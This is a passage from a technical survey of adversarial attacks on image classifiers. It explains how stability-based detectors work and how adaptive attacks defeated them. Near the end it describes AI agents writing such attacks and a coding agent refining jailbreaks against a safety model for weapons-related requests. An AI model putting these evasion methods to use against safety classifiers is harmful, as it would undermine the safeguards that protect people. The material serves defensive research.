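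A reproduction by Zhou (2019) reported similar results on MNIST, where the vote's accuracy under OptMargin was 4% on the ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. This is only modest support because the reproduction was a course project.

He et al. tested a corrector that takes a majority vote but did not test a detector that requires 95% agreement. Their distance measurements show only that the defender's samples usually fall short of the boundary in at least half of the directions. The flat-boundary calculation suggests that many OptMargin inputs would also pass the stricter check, but the MNIST results show that this calculation can be far off.

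OptMargin does not clearly achieve lower distortion than a well-tuned high-confidence attack. On MNIST, it roughly doubled the minimal distortion, while Cao's untargeted combined attack beat the vote with 17% more than the minimum. The networks differed, so the comparison is loose, but OptMargin's long offsets probably pushed the input deeper than a majority vote required. In tests by He and colleagues, OptMargin did need much less distortion than a high-confidence attack with κ fixed at 40, which averaged 0.214 on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10. Against adversarially trained networks, the fixed setting also succeeded on only 28% of images for MNIST and 73% for CIFAR-10, partly because the standard implementation returns nothing if it can't reach the full lead, even if it has already found an image that fools the model.

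### What the attack costs

OptMargin evaluates 20 times as many points as an ordinary attack, while the defender's vote evaluates 100 times as many as an ordinary classifier. He and colleagues conclude that OptMargin slows the attacker by a smaller factor than the vote slows the defender. The difference is larger for Cao's original vote, which used 1,000 samples.

Attacking one image takes far more computation than defending it. The search runs up to 1,000 steps for each of four values of $c$, so with 20 points it can need 80,000 gradient calculations. The slowest case took about eight minutes per image on a 2016 consumer graphics card. But the attacker runs the search only once for each adversarial input, while the defender has to run the vote on every input, nearly all of which are clean.

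### Choosing what to optimise

OptMargin sums losses over neighbours, and the form of those losses matters. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers that vote over Gaussian noise. An earlier attack on such classifiers averaged the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, over noisy copies of the input, and worked poorly. Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

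In an example with two classes and two neighbours, the true class has probability 0.9 at one neighbour of the first candidate and 0.0001 at the other. For the second candidate, it has probability 0.2 at both neighbours.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours the model gets wrong | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average of the losses | 4.66 | 1.61 |
| Loss of the average probability | 0.80 | 1.61 |

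Maximising the average loss can favour an input with one extremely wrong neighbour and one that is still right over an input that fools the model at both neighbours, because the one extreme loss dominates the average. Maximising the loss of the average probability favours the input that fools the model at both. OptMargin also avoids the problem, because its loss term for each neighbour stops at zero once the model misclassifies that neighbour.

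Cao attacked only the plain classifier, on the grounds that a majority vote has no usable gradient. Salman and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each neighbour's vote with the model's probabilities, which change smoothly. They reused the same noise samples at every step, as OptMargin does, and found little benefit from using more than 128. They also tried a version that used only the model's outputs, without gradients, but it was weak, probably because its estimates of which direction to move the input were too noisy.

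The stability penalty in the adaptive attack by Kalita and Singh can hinder the attack, because it penalises neighbours that disagree with the input's current answer even while that answer is still correct. At first, it therefore helps keep the image correctly classified. This probably explains much of the failure at the highest stability weight, where only 9% of attacks changed the answer even with a budget of 8/255. At the lower weight of 1, 86% of attacks changed the answer with the same budget, though the consistency score still had an AUROC of 0.67. A loss like OptMargin's, which rewards only misclassified neighbours, would remove this conflict.

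### Regions that contain only adversarial inputs

An attacker who samples only a few neighbours can't be sure that the rest also fool the model. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes how an attacker with only query access can submit many random neighbours of a candidate and calculate a lower bound on the probability that a random neighbour fools the model. The defender calculates the agreement rate in much the same way.

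Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, go further and prove that every image in a region fools the model. Their method, PARADE, works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary attack many times and fit a box around the adversarial images it finds.
2. Use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's logits, to test whether the whole box is adversarial.
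3. If the proof fails, use those bounds to shrink the box where necessary while keeping it as wide as possible elsewhere.
4. Repeat until the proof succeeds.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 neurons, this took around two minutes per region, and the median region held about $10^{573}$ images. Cao's hypercube, which covers about 11 brightness levels per pixel, contains around $10^{3199}$ images, so a proved region of the median size covers a negligible share of the neighbourhood the vote samples.

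The middle of such a region still makes a good attack. Dimitrov and colleagues tested it against a defence that votes over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. They measured how far from each adversarial image the vote provably kept returning the same wrong answer. On average, this distance was two to six times larger than for the individual attacks used to build the regions. The method cannot yet be used on ImageNet because the verifiers it relies on do not scale that far.

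Their work also shows that a high average success rate across a region can hide a much lower rate in part of it. Using expectation over transformation on an MNIST network, they built 24 regions of rotated, rescaled and sheared digits in which an average of 95.5% of sampled images fooled the model. They then tested the corner of each region nearest the original image, taking a tenth of the region's width in each dimension. Fewer than half of the images fooled the model in 14 of the 24 corners, including nine where none did. A check that sampled the whole region would find high agreement, while one that sampled only the corner would often find the correct answer.

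### Measuring boundary distances in many directions

He et al. also proposed a defence against their own attack. Their detector measures the distance from the input to the decision boundary in each of many random directions and records which class lies on the other side, whereas a majority vote only counts the classifier's answers at one distance from the input.

For CIFAR-10, it uses 1,000 random orthogonal directions and moves outwards in steps of 2 (RMS, on the 0 to 255 scale) until the predicted class changes. For MNIST, it searches 784 directions both forwards and backwards, in steps of 0.02. Around inputs from minimal attacks, the boundary was close in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the original one. OptMargin inputs were farther from the boundary and had a wider mix of neighbouring classes, but they were still closer to the boundary than clean images.

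The result depends on which directions a defender examines. Roth and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction and found the opposite order, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 for adversarial inputs and 0.27 for clean ones. The two results are compatible because random directions rarely point towards the nearest boundary.

On MNIST, no single cut-off on the minimum or median distance separated clean images from OptMargin inputs. He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the whole sorted list of distances, together with figures for how much of the surroundings belongs to the one, two or three most common neighbouring classes. They trained one version on minimal attacks and another on OptMargin inputs:

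| Network and training attack | Clean images flagged | Minimal attacks missed | OptMargin inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, minimal | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST with adversarial training, minimal | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
| MNIST with adversarial training, OptMargin | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, minimal | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
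| CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, minimal | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

He and colleagues report a worst-case accuracy of 90.4% on MNIST, meaning the accuracy on whichever kind of input the detector handles worst. For the best version of the detector, that is clean images, of which it flags 9.6%. On the same measure, the majority vote scores at most 10%.

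The detector was trained on minimal attacks and was far better at detecting these than OptMargin, a stronger attack. It missed 74.1% of OptMargin inputs on the ordinary MNIST network. False alarms would also be a serious problem, because if one input in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

Attacks with larger distortions were harder to detect, even for versions of the detector trained on them. Against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, with an RMS distortion of 8, the detector missed 32.9% of attacks and flagged 20.0% of clean images. On ImageNet, it missed 41% of attacks and flagged 39% of clean images, not much better than guessing. OptMargin's average distortion on CIFAR-10 was 1.13, so an attacker with the common distortion limit of 8/255 could place inputs much deeper.

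The measurements are also slow. A clean image took about 70 seconds on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Minimal attacks were much faster to examine because the search in each direction stops at the boundary, so the defender spends the most time on clean inputs.

### Whether an attacker could copy clean surroundings

He et al. left open whether an attacker could produce inputs whose surrounding boundaries look like those of clean images. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on their detector since, and Zhou could not reproduce the detector. The 90.4% figure therefore applies to attacks that ignored the detector.

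The defence's step-by-step search gives an attacker no direct gradient, but this is unlikely to stop attackers for long. OptMargin already controls the model's predictions at a chosen distance in 19 directions. An attacker could optimise for wrong predictions at several distances, out to where a clean image would typically meet a boundary. This would take more computation and probably distort the image more.

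Attacks on related detectors suggest that adversarial inputs can evade detection by imitating clean ones. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) attacked the noise test of Roth and colleagues by collecting the logits of clean images with and without noise, then searching for adversarial inputs with similar logits. The resulting inputs were nearly as robust to noise as clean ones. When the defender retrained a detector on these inputs, a new round of the attack evaded it, and this continued through repeated retraining.

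Placing an adversarial input deeper can also make it detectable, because an input that withstands noise may lie unusually far from the nearest decision boundary. Yu and colleagues added a second test to check for this, but Tramèr and colleagues found inputs that passed both tests.

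## Tests that reject inputs for being too stable as well as too unstable

Random noise rarely changes the model's answer on a clean image, but a small step in a well-chosen direction does. A deep adversarial input, such as one produced by OptMargin, is also stable under random noise, but it may not be as close to a decision boundary, and its logit margin may be larger than that of clean images. A defence can therefore set two limits and reject inputs whose answers are too easy or too hard to change.

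### Why one limit leaves a gap

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, built a detector that flags an input if standard attacks can change its answer in only a few steps. To justify it, they computed CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest change that would alter the model's answer, for 100 images from each dataset and for attacked versions of them:

| Inputs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
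|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

A single CLEVER score can take 19 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image, so the detector counts attack steps instead.

The Carlini-Wagner inputs lie almost exactly on the boundary, so this rule should catch them easily. But PGD at a budget of 8/255 pushes inputs much further past the boundary. Roth and colleagues found that its adversarial images were on average slightly further from the nearest boundary than clean ones, so a rule that flags only fragile inputs would accept many of them. Zhao and colleagues added a separate detector for heavily distorted images to catch these deeper attacks. They report that this detector and adversarial training together reduced the success rate of their adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%.

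### The log-odds test

The noise test of Roth and colleagues measures how much ground the predicted class loses to each other class when noise is added. Let $y$ be the class the model predicts for the input $x$, let $z$ be any other class, and let η be random noise. The change in the gap between the two logits is

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big]$$

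A positive value means that $z$ has gained on $y$. Some pairs of classes drift together more than others even on clean images, so the test subtracts the clean average $\mu_{y,z}$, divides by the clean standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$, and averages over the noise:

$$\bar g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right]$$

It flags the input if this score reaches the threshold for at least one class:

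$$\max_{z \neq y}\big\{\bar g_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\big\} \geq 0$$

With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, each with its own average, standard deviation and threshold. If the model classifies an image as "dog", the test makes nine comparisons and flags the image if any score exceeds its threshold. The class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most is also the test's prediction of the true class.

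As Roth and colleagues increased the noise on PGD images, the true class's probability at first rose faster than that of any other rival to the predicted class, but it never became the highest. Measuring scores captured this rise, which a majority vote would have missed because the wrong class still won.

On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of PGD attacks at 8/255 on a wide residual network, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6% of attacks at 2/255, with false alarm rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. It detected 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

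Roth and colleagues also tried an attack designed for the defence, which ran PGD on the average loss over 100 copies of the image perturbed with the detector's own noise. The test still detected 71.4% of these attacks on the wide network, at a false alarm rate of 4.5%. They found that computing gradients through the test itself worked less well than averaging over noise.

### Two ways to fail the test

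Tramèr and colleagues worked out why that attack failed by splitting the statistic in two. Leaving out the standardisation, the average change in the gap is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{f_y(x) - f_z(x)}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over $z$ on the input without noise, and $s_1$ is minus the average lead under noise. An input can therefore fail because noise removes its lead, which makes $s_1$ large, or because its lead without noise is abnormally large, which makes $s_2$ large.

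Some invented numbers show how different attacks fail. Suppose the test flags any input that loses more than 2 logits of its lead:

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Minimal Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |

The Carlini-Wagner input has an ordinary lead and loses it as soon as noise is added. The PGD input keeps a lead of 18 under noise, more than twice that of the clean image, so a check of the agreement rate would accept it. The log-odds test flags it because that lead has fallen from 30. In practice, the test therefore also works as an upper limit on confidence.

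Averaging PGD over noise makes the input more stable, but the attack still maximises a loss that keeps rising as the wrong class's lead grows, so the lead can become abnormally large. To pass, the attacker needs an input at least as stable as a typical clean image but no more confident.

### Matching the logits of a clean image

Tramèr and colleagues achieved this by copying a real example. To turn a cat into a "dog", they take a clean photograph of a dog, $x_t$, record its logits, and use PGD to find an altered cat $x'$ that minimises

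$$\|f(x') - f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the full list of logits. The loss is zero when the altered cat has exactly the logits of the real dog. Going further into the "dog" region would raise the loss again, so this attack has a natural stopping point that ordinary PGD lacks.

They used the defence's released code for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Every attack fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Detection rate |
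|---|---|
| PGD averaged over noise, as Roth and colleagues reported | 71.4% |
| Logit matching, detector with one noise source | 17% |
| Logit matching, detector with ten noise sources | 10% |
| Logit matching with EOT | 0% |

Plain logit matching controls only the logits on the input itself, so it fixes $s_2$ but does not control $s_1$. The final version also uses EOT to match the dog's logits across noisy copies of the altered cat. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but with the wrong objective. The detector flagged 0% of these attacks, which is below its false alarm rate on clean images.

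The detector with ten noise sources, which used Gaussian and uniform noise at several strengths, ran the model thousands of times per image but caught fewer attacks than the simpler version. An alarm from any source flags the input, so each extra source adds false alarms, and the defender must loosen every threshold to keep the total fixed. If ten scores were independent and normally distributed, holding the overall false alarm rate at 5% would mean raising each threshold from 1.6 to 2.6 standard deviations above the clean average.

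To justify this drawback, the extra sources would have to expose attacks that one source missed, and they can do so only through differences in $s_1$. Because $s_2$ contains no noise, it is the same for all ten sources. Once an attacker has brought the lead down to a normal level, it is normal in all ten scores.

Tramèr and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on adversarially trained networks, where it is hard to match the logits of an image from another class. They leave the defence that combines adversarial training with these tests as an exercise for the reader.

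### An independent attack, and attackers without the weights

*Are Odds Really Odd?* reached nearly the same attack independently, but its logit mimicry copies the target class's average logits, with and without noise, instead of those of one image. The loss gives the noisy logits three times the weight of the noiseless ones. These are the detection rates on a CIFAR-10 network at a 5% false alarm rate, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1:

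| Noise level in the test | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle column supports the diagnosis of Tramèr and colleagues. Averaging over noise helps the attacker at most noise levels, but with averaging alone, the detector still catches about half of the attacks or more.

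Retraining the detector did not help for long. A detector trained on the mimicry inputs caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker optimised against it as well. Another detector, retrained over many rounds of attack, ended up catching 2.9%. Both of these final rates are below the 5% false alarm rate.

The log-odds test resists attacks better when the attacker cannot see the model's weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who submit training images to the defence, record the labels it returns, train their own copy of the model on those labels, and attack the copy. On CIFAR-10, the test raised the share of attacks that failed by an average of 19.3 percentage points over no defence, across attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. The largest reported gain was 31.9 points, against an attacker with all the data.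 On Fashion-MNIST, the average gain was only 2.3 points.

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the alarms hinder this attacker, because a flagged query returns no class label and so leaves less data for training the copy. They left out attacks that work from queries alone, because even slight randomness in a defence tends to disrupt such attacks. Their results don't show how the test would fare against an attacker who queries it persistently and averages out the noise. The attackers also trained their copies only to reproduce labels and didn't try to keep the logit lead normal.

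### Requiring stability and closeness together

Yu and colleagues made the upper limit explicit. Their detector applies three tests and rejects an input that fails any of them:

- **Noise:** the class probabilities must not change much when Gaussian noise is added.
- **Targeted steps:** a gradient attack must be able to move the input into a chosen other class within a set number of steps.
- **Untargeted steps:** a gradient attack must be able to move it out of its current class within a set number of steps.

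The step tests run an attack on the input, which may itself be adversarial. If the attack takes too many steps, the input is farther from the decision boundary than a clean image should be. Yu and colleagues base this test on theoretical results that natural images in high dimensions lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier.

On ImageNet, they found the trade-off they had hoped for. They ran an attack optimised only to fool the model and pass the noise test. After about 100 steps, its images began to look as stable as clean ones. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to move them into another class began to rise above the clean range. After 400 steps, the attack images and clean images hardly overlapped on that measure.

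A full attack on the detector has to satisfy all three tests at once. Yu and colleagues minimised a sum of four terms:

$$\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

Minimising $L_1$ makes the model choose the target class. $L_2$ is the average change in the class probabilities under noise. $L_3$ is small if one gradient step towards a random other class reaches that class, and $L_4$ is small if one step away from the target class leaves it. The weight λ was set to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10 so that nearly every attack fooled the classifier.

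The step size of the search, called the learning rate, determined which test the attack failed. These are detection rates on ImageNet with PGD's loss, an L∞ budget of 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 20%:

| Learning rate | Noise test | Targeted steps | Untargeted steps | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

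The noise test caught most of the attacks at the lowest learning rate, and the targeted steps caught most of them at the highest. The combined detector always caught at least 49%, while two earlier detectors caught almost none when attacked in a similar way. In the first row, the combined detector caught fewer attacks than the noise test alone, probably because its three tests share one allowance of false alarms.

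Yu and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see only the detector's decisions. They used the boundary attack, which needs no gradients, and found that it could get past the noise test alone but had much more trouble once they added the step tests.

Even on these figures, the detector would be hard to use. Halving the false alarm rate to 10% cut the worst-case detection rate on ImageNet to 26%. Checking a clean image took about five seconds, spent mostly on the untargeted steps, which caught almost none of the targeted attacks. Yu and colleagues advise against using it on datasets like CIFAR-10, where their model tolerated only a tenth as much noise and clean images lay comparatively further from the boundary.

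### Why the four-term attack was weak

Yu and colleagues saw $L_3$ stay high throughout the search and concluded that passing one test means failing another. Tramèr and colleagues thought it more likely that the search was bad at minimising four terms at once, which would produce the same curve. Balancing even two terms usually takes careful tuning, and here a single weight had to balance four. They suspected that $L_1$ dominated and that the other terms had little effect on the final image.

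Some of the original results support this. Yu and colleagues also ran the attack without $L_3$ and $L_4$, the terms meant to help it pass the step tests. With the Carlini-Wagner loss and a learning rate of 0.1, removing these terms lowered the detection rate from 60% to 30% at a 10% false alarm rate, which means they had been making the attack worse. The terms did help with PGD's loss, so their effect depended on the other settings.

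The released code also implemented PGD incorrectly, using the raw gradient instead of its sign, so the size of each step varied. When a model is very confident, the gradient of the usual training loss can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is undecided, and the attack barely changes the input. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the problem because, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and 32% of the time with the logit margin. These two rates normally differ by a few percentage points.

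The detector's step tests had the same flaw. They use the number of steps as a stand-in for distance to the boundary, but with raw gradients the count also depends on the model's confidence. An image close to the boundary that the model classifies confidently can need more steps than a less confidently classified image further away. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have been stronger with the standard version.

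### Searching between a clean image and an adversarial one

The attack that defeated the detector has no combined loss. Tramèr and colleagues run 100 steps of standard PGD to get a confident adversarial image $x'$, then consider the straight line between it and the clean image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

At α = 1 the image is stable but too deep. Close to the boundary it is shallow enough but unstable. They look for a point in between that passes both kinds of test. Trying 1,000 evenly spread values of α worked in many cases, but it took several minutes per image and sometimes missed, because the right value could be below 0.0001. A binary search is faster:

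1. Test the midpoint of the current range of α.
2. If the image is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, move towards the clean image.
3. If it is close enough to the boundary but unstable, move towards the adversarial image.
4. If it passes everything, stop. If it fails both kinds of test, start again from a new adversarial image.

(The update rule printed in the paper has the directions in steps 2 and 3 the wrong way round.)

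The interpolation attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. So the tests had seemed to conflict only because the earlier search failed to find inputs that passed them all. The attack used the perturbation budget Yu and colleagues had chosen, an L∞ of 0.1, which is large enough to distort many images visibly. Their own attack was easier to detect at 0.03, and the interpolation attack might also be less effective at that budget.

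The flat-boundary model explains why such a point should usually exist. An adversarial image at depth $d$ has the same agreement rate as a clean image at distance $d$ on the other side, and is equally far from the boundary. Any pair of limits that accepts the clean image therefore accepts the adversarial one, which the attacker can reach with a distortion of $2d$. Roth and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.27 for clean CIFAR-10 images, so the distortion would average 0.54 in L2, less than a third of what a budget of 8/255 allows.

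If the boundary curves around the wrong class, the attacker has to move the input deeper into that class to make it equally stable, and the upper limit may then exclude it. For the gentle curve that matched Cao's CIFAR-10 results, noise of σ = 0.01 would add only about 0.01 to the depth. A curve should help the defender more on ImageNet, because the detector uses ten times as much noise there and the images have about fifty times as many pixel values, but the search still succeeded.

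### Whether AI agents can write these attacks

After designing a separate attack for each of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack, the best automated package at the time, had been run on four of the same defences. On two of them it only partly succeeded, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack could not be applied to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues also argued informally that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

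That argument works against a fixed attack, but it is much weaker against a program that reads the defence's code and writes a new attack, as AI agents based on language models now do. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, set agents this task on 75 image defences, of which 51 are implementations released with research papers and 24 are simplified versions from a teaching course. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defended model. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

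In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably do better. During training, the models might have seen published breaks of some of the defences, but giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much in early tests.

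Agents can automate some adaptive attacks, so the 2020 claim is wrong as a general statement. But the standard for success is lower than the one Tramèr and colleagues set themselves, because a defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls from 90% to 44%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them, so the original defence may still work even when an attack succeeds.

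Their agent went through four stages, and the counts for the best single model in the first version show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many gradient steps | 11 |

Twenty of the 51 failed before any attack began. Some of these were randomised defences, where the agent had a correct version but didn't recognise it because the outputs never matched exactly. A neighbourhood check that draws fresh noise would cause the same problem. In another case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one it made up, the sum of the pixels, which gave no useful direction.

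Completing all four stages would not have defeated the log-odds test. The final stage is ordinary PGD, which the test withstood even when the attack averaged over noise. Attackers broke the test by noticing that their objective rewarded too much confidence and choosing a different one, and an agent would have to make that kind of discovery itself.

There is evidence that agents can develop stronger attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (ICML 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave a coding agent a set of existing attack algorithms and let it repeatedly modify and test them. Against a safety model, the resulting algorithms succeeded on up to 40% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with at most 10% for existing methods.

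Designers have begun to use AI routinely to tailor attacks. In *APEX* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, GPT-5.4 writes separate attacks for each defence, using feedback from the defended system. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks against each defence for up to ten rounds, but leaves out pixel-level changes like those discussed here.

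People still outperformed automated attacks on some problems in late 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that experts routinely broke language-model defences that existing automated attacks had failed to break. It also notes that the best way to attack image defences had long been for a person to write code and run it. Agents have now started to take over that work.

Automation makes a serious test cheap enough for designers to run before publishing a defence. The agents in the first version of the benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. However, a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is sound. No model in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 does not have.

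## Checks that compare transformed copies of an image

Unlike random noise, which adds detail to an image, blurring the image or reducing its number of colours removes detail, and this may remove part of an attacker's pattern. Checks built on such transformations often need only a few copies, so they need less computation than checks that sample hundreds of noisy ones. But if the transformations are fixed, an attacker can work out exactly which copies the defence will examine.

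### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare a model's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. They simplify the image in three ways:

- **Reducing colour depth** rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. One bit gives two levels, so every value in an MNIST digit becomes black or white. Five bits give 32 levels.
- **Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 × 2 pixels.
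- **Non-local smoothing** searches a larger area for patches that look alike and replaces each patch with their average.

The defence runs the model on the original and on each simplified copy $s_j(x)$, then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. The largest of these sums is the score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_j \sum_i \left|p_i(x) - p_i(s_j(x))\right|$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the model gives an image 90% for "dog", 8% for "cat" and 2% for "truck", and gives a smoothed copy 15%, 83% and 2%. The differences are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which add up to a score of 1.5.

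A defence that classified only the simplified image would be easy to fool. If the simplification reduces colour to one bit, an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look plain grey to a person, but rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the model's outputs on the grey and rounded images catches this attack because the outputs are very different.

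Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceeded it. They then tested up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of them aware of the defence, and counted detections only among attacks that had fooled the model:

| Dataset | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.9% | 84.5% |
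| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.3% | 85.9% |

The threshold is much higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. An MNIST input fails if simplifying it moves more than about 0.15 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, while the limit on CIFAR-10 is 57 points. The model could give "dog" a probability of 99% on the original CIFAR-10 image and 45% on the smoothed copy, and the input would still pass. An attacker on CIFAR-10 therefore needs to preserve only some of the wrong class's probability under smoothing.

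Lower false alarm rates cost many detections. At 0.40% on MNIST, the detection rate was 78.8%, and at 1.28% on CIFAR-10 it was 61.9%.

The older, simpler attacks were the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, the defence detected every L2 Carlini-Wagner attack but only 55% of iterative gradient sign attacks and 21% of fast gradient sign attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the gradient sign attacks escaped detection because they change the image more. That may be true of the fast attack, but the iterative attack had a smaller average L2 distortion (0.37) than the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attacks (0.45 to 0.53), and the defence detected at least 98% of those. The iterative attack probably escaped detection more often because it pushed images further past the decision boundary. It can succeed with any wrong class, so it can cross the nearest boundary and use the rest of its perturbation budget to go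 further, while the Carlini-Wagner attacks had to reach one particular class.

### The first adaptive attack on it

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues made the Carlini-Wagner attack adaptive by adding a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities on the original image and on the simplified copies. Rounding has no useful gradient, so for that step they restarted the search from several random points, hoping that one result would still work after rounding. The attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, 60 times as long as the ordinary attack, and they reported that it always succeeded.

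The original attack targeted an early version of the defence with a threshold of 0.3076. Xu and colleagues repeated it on MNIST with the final threshold, which is about a hundred times stricter. The untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counted, succeeded on 68% of images. Two targeted attacks, which had to produce a particular class, succeeded on 44% and 24%. Many of the resulting digits looked obviously tampered with, so Xu and colleagues also limited how much each pixel could change. At an L∞ limit of 0.3, success fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and to zero for the targeted ones.

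The last figures are weak evidence about an attacker who works within that limit, because Xu and colleagues ran the attack without a limit and then clipped the finished changes. The attack minimises L2 distortion, which tends to produce large changes to a few pixels. Its successful images had an average L∞ distortion of at least 0.79, so clipping at 0.3 removed much of the change that made them work. Their average L2 distortion was only 2.80 in the untargeted case. An L∞ limit of 0.3 allows up to 8.4 on an MNIST image, so an attack that spread its changes over more pixels could have used much more L2 distortion within the limit.

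A better reason to think the defence is hard to beat on MNIST is that an attack hardly changes the rounded copy. A change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel across the cut-off of 0.5 unless the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or white. The model therefore probably still classifies the rounded copy correctly. This protection doesn't extend to colour photographs. With 32 levels, a change of 0.016 can move any pixel value to a neighbouring level, and the common budget of 8/255 allows almost twice that.

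Xu and colleagues also tried drawing the black-and-white cut-off at random from a normal distribution around 0.5. This lowered the untargeted attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Optimising the attack against cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised the rate to 46.5%, with more distortion. Using three fixed cut-offs is a crude version of expectation over transformation (EOT), so a fuller version might do better.

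### Two conditions within one budget

The attacker's problem is the same for all these checks. Given a clean image $x$ of class $y$, the attacker needs an image $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$\|x'-x\| \leq \varepsilon, \qquad C(x') \neq y, \qquad S(x') \geq \tau$$

Here $S$ is the check's stability score and τ is its threshold. An attack can fail because no adversarial image within the budget passes the check, which would be a real strength of the defence, or because the search missed an image that does pass.

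Most attack designers combine the two goals, fooling the classifier and passing the check, into a weighted sum with a fixed weight, then search for the lowest total. This can miss a solution that meets both goals, whatever the weight. For example, three invented candidates could each have one number for the classifier and one for the check, where a negative number means that the attacker has met that condition.

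| Candidate | Classifier | Check | Total with weight $w$ on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 5 | −20 + 5w |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 − w |
| C | 4 | −3 | 4 − 3w |

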